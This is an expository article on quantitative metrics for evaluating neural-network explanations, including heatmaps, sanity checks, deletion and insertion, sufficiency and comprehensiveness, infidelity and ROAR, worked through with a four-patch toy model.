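# Evaluating explanations of neural networks with quantitative metrics

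## What an explanation of a neural network claims

Explainable artificial intelligence, or interpretability research, is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how a trained model reaches its outputs and what its internal parts represent. It mainly studies neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training rather than by hand. The field produces new explanation methods quickly, and metrics for evaluating them have multiplied too. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) counted 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications that propose or use evaluation metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups.

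In this literature, an explanation is a statement, picture or set of scores used to make a claim about how a model produced an output or what one of its parts represents. The claim can be false, but it has to be stated precisely before anyone can measure how far it is from the truth. This takes care, because two people can interpret the same coloured picture as different claims.

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. The last layer of an image classifier outputs one number per class, called the class score (or logit), and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction. An explanation of a prediction usually concerns one class score, such as why the score for "basketball" was so high for a certain photograph.

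"High" is relative to a baseline input, which stands for the absence of whatever the explanation gives credit to. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a black image for object recognition, partly because the network's output for it is close to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common baselines, including the average input, a random draw from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. The choice of baseline affects the result. In integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, one factor in each pixel's score is the difference between that pixel and the baseline. A black pixel therefore scores exactly zero against a black baseline, even if it is part of a zebra's stripe and the network relies on the stripe.

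### Three forms of explanation

A heatmap, or attribution, scores each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, by its contribution to one output. Sundararajan and colleagues show one for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, in which integrated gradients gives weight to pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. This heatmap amounts to a claim that the leaf pixels moved the class score, relative to the baseline, by roughly the amounts shown, and the claim is false if the network ignores leaves. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heatmaps as claims of this kind and suggest stress-testing them by erasing the parts with the highest scores and checking whether the output changes, which is the idea behind removal tests.

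Many heatmap methods guarantee that their scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. This guarantee constrains only the total, so a heatmap that put the whole total on one irrelevant corner of the image would still satisfy it.

Other explanations describe a part of the network across many inputs instead of explaining a single prediction. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines such a part, or unit, as any single number that depends on the input. A unit can be a neuron, a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted sum of neurons), or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and each feature in the dictionary is a latent. The description of a unit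 usually names a concept, which is a property people have a word for, such as "striped" or "past tense". When one direction seems too narrow to represent a concept, researchers use several directions together and call them a concept subspace.

Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron and six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates only on the first three, so "pets" is the right description. "Dog" is wrong because it leaves out the cat. "Animal" covers all three images that activate the neuron, but it is wrong because it implies that the bear, the monkey and the flamingo should activate it too. A description therefore makes two claims, one about which inputs activate the unit and one about which do not, and either can be wrong.

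Even a perfect description of what a unit responds to does not show how the unit affects the model's output. A neuron could respond to pets but have almost no effect on any class score. The claim that it has an effect needs a separate test, in which researchers change the unit's activation while the model runs and observe the result. This is called steering.

The remaining form combines the other two. An ordinary heatmap shows where the evidence lies in the image but not why a given pixel counted. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) therefore split one heatmap into several, using a method called disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA). For a photograph of a basketball game, they split the heatmap for the "basketball" score from VGG16, a widely used image classifier, into four, which they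 interpreted as the court, the players' outfits, the faces and the ball.

DRSA makes the split at an intermediate layer of the network. It rotates the activations there onto new axes and then straight back, so the network's output stays the same. It groups the new axes into subspaces, one for each component, and picks the rotation so that the subspaces capture what contributes to the class score. It then works backwards, attributing the class score to the subspaces and each subspace's share to the pixels. Each pixel gets four scores instead of one, and under mild assumptions the four add up to the pixel's score in the ordinary heatmap.

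The sum is again guaranteed, this time by rotating forth and back, so a random rotation would also yield four heatmaps with the correct total. The claims that the components are distinct and that each stands for one thing could be false. Two of the four might both follow the ball, or the "faces" component might also respond to raised arms. Disentanglement scores try to measure this. DRSA works without concept labels, so people named the "outfits" subspace after looking at pictures, and that name can be wrong in the same ways as "animal" for the pets neuron.

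### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can have one without the other, but people's opinions of an explanation are easily mistaken for a judgment of whether it is true. Suppose developers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a classifier. It will produce fluent reasons for each decision, but those reasons may have had nothing to do with the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who receives such an explanation with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend will take it for the model's actual grounds.

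An explanation can help its users without accurately describing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they rely on the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though every heatmap is a false account of the model's reasoning.

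The difficulty is greatest when a heatmap looks strange. Suppose a heatmap for "butterfly" highlights only the leaf. The explanation method may be bad, and the network in fact relied on the wings. Or the method may be good, and the network relies on leaves because the butterflies in its training photographs sat on them. The heatmap is then correct and useful for understanding the model. Nauta and colleagues stress that visual inspection cannot distinguish these cases. Dembinsky and colleagues add that a sensible-looking heatmap is also ambiguous. It may come from a sound model and a faithful explanation, or from a flawed model whose faulty explanation happens to highlight the butterfly. A viewer who judges by appearance reaches the right conclusion only when the model is sound and the explanation is faithful.

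Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the errors of the model, the errors of the explanation method and the side effects of altering the input.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. This seems right for most networks. Plausibility still has value, however. Dembinsky and colleagues regard studies with people as the gold standard for testing whether explanations help anyone.

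Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simpler than the model loses information and will therefore always differ from the model on some inputs. They call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, and for measuring where an explanation is faithful enough to use.

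### A model with four patches

The argument against human judgement has an exception, which is a model simple enough for people to understand completely. Cut an image into four patches, A, B, C and D. Each patch is present (1) or removed (0), where removing a patch means putting the baseline in its place. The class score is

2·max(A, B) + C

The term max(A, B) equals 1 if at least one of A and B is present. The full image scores 3 and the empty one scores 0. A and B are redundant, so the first one added raises the score by 2 and the second adds nothing. A network that can recognise a bicycle from either wheel behaves in the same way. C always adds 1, and D has no effect.

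Here are two heatmaps for the full image.

| Patch | What it adds to the score | Shapley value | Single-removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 if B is absent, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 if A is absent, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 3 | 1 |

A patch's single-removal effect is how far the score falls when that patch alone is removed from the full image. Removing A leaves the score at 3 because B is still there, so A gets 0, and B gets 0 for the same reason. Removing C lowers the score to 2, so C gets 1. Removing D changes nothing, so D gets 0. Occlusion, a common method that covers one part of an image at a time, works this way.

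Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a jointly earned sum among the players. Here the calculation starts with the empty image, adds the patches one by one in some order, and credits each patch with the rise in score when it is added. In the order D, B, C, A, the credits are 0 for D, 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for A. In the order A, B, C, D, patch A gets 2 and B gets 0. A patch's Shapley value is its average credit over all 24 orders. A comes before B in 12 of them and gets 2 each time, and it gets 0 in the other 12, so A and B each have a Shapley value of 1.

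Both procedures belong to a family of methods that *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise the results as one score per feature. The two procedures here remove patches in the same way and measure the same model score, so their heatmaps differ only because they summarise the results differently. Both also have some basic desirable properties, such as giving equal scores to patches with interchangeable roles and zero to a patch that never changes the model's score.

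The case for (1, 1, 1, 0) is that it accounts for the whole score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have three properties together: the scores sum to the model's output (after a constant for the baseline), absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows or stays the same in every context. Covert and colleagues also favour Shapley values, and warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to features that matter a great deal as a group. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents a small network with the same redundancy, in which setting either of two inputs to zero leaves the output unchanged, and counts this as a failure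 of removal methods.

The zeros are still correct, because removing either A or B alone leaves the score unchanged. That is the relevant result for someone who wants to know whether damage to one part of an input would alter a decision. The Shapley value of A, which is 1, is an average over cases such as removing A from the full image, which changes the score by 0, and adding A to the empty image, which raises it by 2. No single addition or removal of A changes the score by 1. Single removal also takes much less computation, since it needs only one altered input per patch. Exact Shapley values in general require the score of every subset of patches, which means 16 subsets here and over a million for an image of twenty patches, so in practice researchers estimate them from samples.

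Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar dispute over a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley approach gives each input half. They thought preferring one answer was "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey go further and say that the question of which attribution is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers.

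People might wrongly take (0, 0, 1, 0) to mean that A and B played no part, when removing both lowers the model's score from 3 to 1. They might also wrongly take (1, 1, 1, 0) to mean that losing A would hurt as much as losing C. No list of four numbers can match the model on every combination of patches. A and B would each have to be worth 2, because each scores 2 alone, but the pair together would also have to be worth 2 rather than 4. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption that fails here, which is that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Because A and B do not, any heatmap of this model has to leave something out.

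## Why example pictures are weak evidence

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers published between 2014 and 2020 and recorded how each evaluated the method it introduced. Of these papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked right. Some 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study, though fewer than a quarter of those studies recruited domain experts. Over the period, the share of papers with only examples fell, while the share with user studies stayed around 20%.

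Some quantitative scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, such as a score for how well a heatmap covers the object a person would point to. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation, and 73 of the papers they surveyed measured only one of them. That property was often coherence, which is agreement with what people already believe about the task.

Later surveys counted different things. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from the 2023 to 2025 editions of three large machine learning conferences. The model classified 56% as claiming to test faithfulness and 11% as claiming a user study. These figures don't measure how good the tests were, and the model agreed with the researchers on 22 of the 25 answers they checked by hand. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer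 Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a decade of titles and abstracts and found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. This is probably an undercount, because the search missed studies that an abstract left out or described in unexpected words. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%. Many of the studies they found asked participants little more than whether an output seemed explainable.

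Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people, mostly academics, who had used explanation methods in a recent project. About three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful. Yet 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

### Selection and expectation

Suppose a method produces a convincing heatmap for one image in ten. An author who looks through a hundred images has a better than 99% chance of finding at least three convincing heatmaps to print. Readers who see only those three cannot distinguish this method from one that works every time. This can happen without dishonesty, since most people choose clear examples when they make a figure. Dembinsky and colleagues list such cherry-picking among the main risks of judging explanations by eye.

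Selecting examples is a bigger problem because viewers have trouble recognising a bad heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) placed heatmaps from several common methods next to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained network, so its output cannot explain one. Yet that output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps, and the edges often fell on the object the network had named. Someone who expects a bird classifier to rely on the bird will take the bird's outline as confirmation. Dembinsky and colleagues add that developers are prone to this bias when they judge their own systems, and that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining that explanation.

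Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. They analysed a network with a single layer, which slides a 3×3 filter over a grey image, replaces negative results with zero and adds up what remains. The simplest heatmap for such a network is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. For the pixel in row i and column j it is

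Σ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l), summed over k and l from −1 to 1

Here w(k, l) are the nine filter weights, and a is 1 where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured region, a has the same value everywhere, so all the pixels get the same gradient. Near an edge, a can switch between 0 and 1, and the gradient changes with it. The edge can therefore appear in the heatmap even if the weights are random and the network has learned nothing.

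In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared heatmap methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. In their example of a malignant case, every method that explains a particular class score marked the lesion. They then removed patches from the test scans in the order each heatmap ranked them and tracked the network's confidence, which should drop quickly if the ranking is right. Average confidence over the whole removal was 0.34 for the two best methods, 0.42 for HiResCAM and 0.51 for a random order. These averages include scans without lesions, so they do not prove that any heatmap in the example was wrong, but nobody could have predicted the gap from the example. The two best methods also tied on this score although their heatmaps looked noticeably different on scans without a lesion.

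### The parameter randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to catch heatmaps that, like the output of an edge detector, do not depend on what the network learned. Their parameter randomisation test has four steps:

1. Compute heatmaps for a set of images with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmaps again.
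3. Randomise the next layer down as well, recompute, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new heatmaps are to the originals.

Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned. If a heatmap hardly changes afterwards, it cannot have depended on what was learned, so it is useless for tasks such as finding faults in the model.

They measured similarity in several ways. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two heatmaps rank the pixels. It is 1 when the orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness and texture of small patches in the two heatmaps.

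Two methods, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, passed on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on smaller networks for digits and clothing. Grad-CAM combines the activation maps of a late layer, weighted by their effect on the class score. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps stayed almost the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and they were among the most similar to the edge detector's output.

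Integrated gradients heatmaps still showed the shape of a bird after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored plus and minus signs, but fell to about zero almost at once when they included them. For example, suppose four pixels score 4, 3, 2 and 1 before randomisation and 4, −3, −2 and 1 afterwards. Without the signs the two lists are identical and the rank correlation is 1, but with the signs it is 0.2. One factor in each score, the pixel's difference from the baseline, depends only on the image, so the sizes stay similar and a viewer can still see the bird.

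In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still produced a picture that would satisfy most viewers, marking most of the strokes of a handwritten digit as evidence for the prediction.

### Objections to the test

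In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues took 1,000 photographs and replaced the regions each heatmap ranked highest with blurred copies. By this measure, guided backpropagation was clearly more faithful than the gradient and integrated gradients, although it does worse than both in the randomisation test. They found two causes of this conflict in the randomisation test.

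One is the similarity measure. For matching patches A and B from the heatmaps before and after randomisation, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both heatmaps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor shrinks to C / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C), which is close to zero when the variances are large. Low similarity counts as success, so a method that printed random numbers would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, and Binder and colleagues conclude that this accounts for part of the gradient's good result.

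The other cause is that the test randomises layers from the output downwards, which leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If these layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, whether trained or random, and a faithful heatmap should give the grass a low score in both cases. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. A theorem in the paper implies that if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and its contribution under random weights is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing it.

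Some networks barely change in the first stages of weight randomisation. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations past a layer without altering them. When Binder and colleagues randomised the weights of one layer, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a heatmap that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test but would use it only to check whether randomisation affects a method's heatmaps, not to rank the methods that pass. Nauta and colleagues likewise call passing it a necessary but insufficient condition for a correct explanation. A method can also fail in one setting and pass in another. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images that each contained two objects and trained networks to classify only one of them. On these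 tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and passed the test, producing visibly different heatmaps for a random network.

In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways. Their smooth version averages each heatmap over several slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the random variation that improves a method's result on the original test. Instead of comparing pictures, their efficient version randomises the whole network once and measures whether the heatmaps become more complex, meaning that their scores spread more evenly over the image. A method that produces noise for every network shows no such rise, so it gets no credit.

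Neither version has replaced the original. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran the test from the top, from the bottom and on single layers. Binder and colleagues had suggested that starting from the bottom might be more informative, because it destroys the strongly activated features first, but they had not tried it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) kept the order from top to bottom but replaced SSIM with rank correlation because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. This only partly solves the problem, since two heatmaps of independent noise also have a rank correlation of about zero. A low similarity is convincing only if there is also evidence that the original heatmap was more than noise.

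### Illusions about internal features

Researchers also usually rely on examples to describe neurons and other units. They collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and look for what they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to BERT, a language model, using several collections of text. The top sentences for a neuron often suggested a single clear concept in one collection and a different, equally clear concept in another. Directions made up of many neurons behaved the same way.

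"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the fact that any one collection of text covers only a small part of English. The pets neuron from the previous section would mislead people in a similar way. Anyone who searched a collection of photographs with dogs but no cats would call it a dog neuron, because every example they found would support that name.

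Feature visualisation starts from noise rather than a collection of examples, and adjusts an image step by step until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which this procedure produces arbitrary pictures unrelated to what the unit does with photographs. A small added circuit distinguishes photographs from optimised images and treats them differently. Ordinary networks have no such circuit, but Geirhos and colleagues found that they too process optimised images very differently from natural ones. A visualisation may therefore reveal little about how a unit responds to a photograph.

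For SAEs, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a control similar to Adebayo's test in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the activations of trained transformers, the networks behind most current language models, and on the activations of transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. An automated procedure then described each latent from examples of text that activate it and scored how well the description predicted the latent's activations on other text. In many settings, the scores were similar for random and trained transformers.

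The descriptions of the random transformers' latents can be accurate, because a random network still passes on information about which word it received, and a latent can respond to one particular word. A readable latent therefore doesn't by itself show that the transformer learned something. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing against random transformers and measuring how abstract the latents are, since a latent for a single word is much weaker evidence of learning than one for a broader idea. Other researchers instead use a trained transformer and freeze part of the SAE at random values.

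### From pictures to hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research*, argue that the field relies too much on unchecked intuition. Nauta and colleagues quote the paper's demand for "clear, specific, testable and falsifiable hypotheses", which should separate the quality of the explanation method from that of the model. A falsifiable hypothesis rules out some result that could occur. The claim "The heatmap shows that the network looks at the butterfly" rules out almost nothing, because a viewer can interpret nearly any coloured patch near the butterfly as support.

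A better version of the hypothesis would specify the images in advance and predict that replacing the highlighted pixels with the baseline lowers the "butterfly" score more than replacing the same number of randomly chosen pixels. If the score falls equally in both cases, the hypothesis has failed, however good the heatmap looks. A strange-looking but faithful heatmap can pass, because the prediction doesn't specify whether the highlighted pixels lie on the wings or on the leaf. Researchers also test predictions about users by asking people to predict the model's output with and without the explanation.

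Pictures can still suggest hypotheses. Comparing them made the resemblance to edge detectors obvious, and Leavitt and Morcos themselves regard intuition as essential for building understanding.

Pictures can also reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, examined heatmaps for an image classifier that was good at recognising horses. The heatmaps highlighted a source tag, a line of text in the corner of many of the horse photographs in the dataset. No standard metric would have tested for this. However, the heatmaps alone did not establish that the classifier relied on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from horse pictures and added it to a picture of a car, and the classifier's predictions changed accordingly.

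Researchers can make example pictures much more informative with little effort, most simply by choosing them at random and reporting how many there are. If three random heatmaps all look right, the method could still produce bad-looking ones for up to 63% of images, at the usual 95% confidence level. If twenty all look right, the limit falls to 14%. A random sample may miss the failures of a mostly reliable method, so showing the cases with the lowest faithfulness scores as well helps readers see what failure looks like.

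Showing a control next to each heatmap helps keep readers from seeing what they expect. The control could be the output of an edge detector, or the same method's heatmap for a network with random weights. If readers cannot tell which picture came from the trained network, the heatmap is not evidence of what that network learned. Using different colours for positive and negative scores would have revealed the change in integrated gradients that the bird's outline hid. For a neuron or an SAE latent, the examples should include inputs from more than one dataset that activate it weakly or not at all.

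## Testing heatmaps by removing parts of the input

Comparing highlighted pixels with random ones, as in the butterfly example, tests a heatmap at only one cut-off. A full removal test works through the heatmap's whole ranking of pixels. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) described an early version for image classifiers. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced deletion and insertion, the two scores that many later papers report.

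### Deletion and insertion

Deletion measures how quickly the model's score falls as the most important patches disappear:

1. Rank the patches by their values in the heatmap, highest first.
2. Replace the top patch with the baseline and record the model's score.
3. Replace the next patch as well, record the score again, and continue until nothing of the image remains.
4. Plot the scores against the share of the image removed and calculate the area under the curve.

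With n patches, and scores running from s₀ for the full image to sₙ for the empty one, the area is

(s₀/2 + s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ₋₁ + sₙ/2) / n

A small area means the score fell early, so the heatmap ranked the patches that matter near the top. Insertion starts with the empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a large area is good.

The two tests can disagree, as the four-patch model with the class score 2·max(A, B) + C shows.

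| Order | Scores during deletion | Area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D | 3, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1.375 | 0, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 2.125 |
| A, C, B, D | 3, 3, 2, 0, 0 | 1.625 | 0, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.375 |
| Average of all 24 orders | | 1.917 | | 1.917 |

Removing C first works better on deletion, because removing A has no effect while B remains. On insertion, it is better to start with A, since adding A to an empty image raises the model's output by 2 and adding C raises it by only 1. Both orders score better than a random ranking would on average, so both contain real information about the model. Which one is more faithful depends on whether removing parts from the full image or adding them to an empty one matters more.

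Combining the deletion and insertion tests does not distinguish the two orders. "Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned" removes the patches once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measures the area between the two curves. If the baseline is the same, removal from the bottom produces the same images as insertion, in reverse. The area between the curves is therefore the insertion area minus the deletion area, which is 0.75 for both orders.

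Both tests also use only the ranking, so neither can show whether a heatmap's actual values are right. The Shapley heatmap (1, 1, 1, 0) has a three-way tie at the top, so it is compatible with either order in the table. The single-removal heatmap (0, 0, 1, 0) puts C first but leaves A, B and D tied. Its deletion area is 1.375 if A and B happen to come next, but 1.875, barely better than random, if D happens to come second.

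The choice of baseline matters here too. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant grey for deletion but a blurred copy of the image for insertion, because a plain canvas can create false evidence. If the first region restored is oval, for example, the classifier may label the image a balloon. Blurring avoids the sharp outline, but it works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained, so the score hardly changes.

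*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion is the better test because it starts close to a real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one. The paper also observes that sharp heatmaps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out heatmaps on insertion. It suggests that this is why RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' method, does so well on insertion. The paper's own method does best on deletion, the test it recommends. Reporting only one of the two scores may therefore favor heatmaps for being sharp or spread out as much as for being accurate.

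### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Explanations of text classifiers often select a set of words, called a rationale, instead of scoring every word. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the words that supported each label, introduced two scores for rationales. Let s(x) be the score of the full input x and R the selected features. Then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

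comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means the selected features alone nearly preserve the score. Comprehensiveness should be high, since a high value means the score depends on those features. To apply either formula to a heatmap, researchers select its k highest-ranked features.

In the four-patch model, selecting one patch gives the same reversal as before.

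| Selected patch | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| C | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

A is better on sufficiency because it preserves more of the score by itself, while C is better on comprehensiveness because nothing replaces it. The two metrics also rank pairs of patches differently. A and C together have a perfect sufficiency of 0 but a comprehensiveness of only 1, while A and B have a sufficiency of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 2. Selecting A, B and C gives the best result on both metrics, 0 and 3, but the explanation then covers most of the image. Comparisons are fair only between selections of the same size.

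Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are still in regular use. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, proposed a method that ranks features by how much they differ between altered inputs that change a prediction and altered inputs that do not. They tested it on two medical datasets and, because it scored better on both measures, concluded that its explanations were more faithful. Improving both scores is stronger evidence than improving one, since a change that improves one can worsen the other, but the result applies only to the baseline and selection sizes used. "ERASER" was more cautious and called measuring faithfulness "a topic ripe for additional research".

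### Infidelity

Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), tests the heatmap's values and not just their order. It treats the heatmap as a prediction of how far the score will fall and measures the average squared error:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the heatmap and I is the change subtracted from the input. When the change removes whole patches, φ·I is the sum of the heatmap's values for those patches, and the expression in square brackets is the observed fall in the score. Lower infidelity is better. The researcher chooses the set of changes to average over, and this choice can determine the result.

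| Patches removed | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and B together | 4 | 0 |
| Any of the 16 subsets, equally often | 1 | 0.5 |

The single-removal heatmap has no error in the first row, because its values are the effects of removing one patch at a time. The Shapley heatmap is wrong by 1 for A and by 1 for B, so its mean squared error is 2/4. Removing A and B together lowers the score by 2. The Shapley heatmap predicts this correctly, while the single-removal heatmap predicts 0 and has a squared error of 4.

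The lowest possible infidelity in the last row is 0.3, which neither heatmap achieves. The heatmap (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, −0.2) does. It gives a negative value to D, a patch with no effect on the model, because this reduces the average error elsewhere. A method designed to minimise infidelity would therefore wrongly indicate that D affects the model.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed another four-feature model and three heatmaps for it. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each ranked a different heatmap best, even though adding a feature to this model never lowers its score. The paper attributes such conflicts to different interpretations of what an explanation claims, not to measurement error.

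### Inputs the network has never seen

The four-patch model gives a sensible score for every combination of patches, but a real network may not, because its training images had no grey holes. When removing part of an image lowers the score, the cause may be the loss of important evidence, or merely that the altered image is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on.

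In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested ResNet-50, an image classifier with an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there. The original network could not use it because it had not been trained on images like these.

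They also created artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as they removed features in this order, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

This problem may affect some heatmaps more than others, which would make comparisons between methods unreliable. Removing a heatmap's top pixels leaves a very different image when they form a single block than when they are scattered across the input, and a network may handle one of these images far better than the other.

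The problem also makes the scores easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) used a detector to recognise texts with missing words and changed the model's behaviour only on those. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention, a network's internal weighting of words, from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65. The explanations had not become any better. The model still gave the same answers on ordinary text, and its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

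### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called Remove and Retrain (ROAR). For each explanation method, they computed heatmaps for all the training and test images, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the modified images. If the heatmaps are good, the new network's accuracy should fall sharply, because the informative pixels are missing from the training images as well.

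The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over several noisy copies of an image, was worse than a single heatmap. The only variants that clearly beat the random ranking were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance. These findings held on ImageNet and on two smaller datasets of food and bird photographs.

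ROAR takes a lot of computation because it requires training many networks. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods at five removal levels on three datasets and trained five networks for each combination, or 1,350 in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used eight methods, five levels and three repetitions, which required 120 networks, so the test covered only CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, and not ImageNet.

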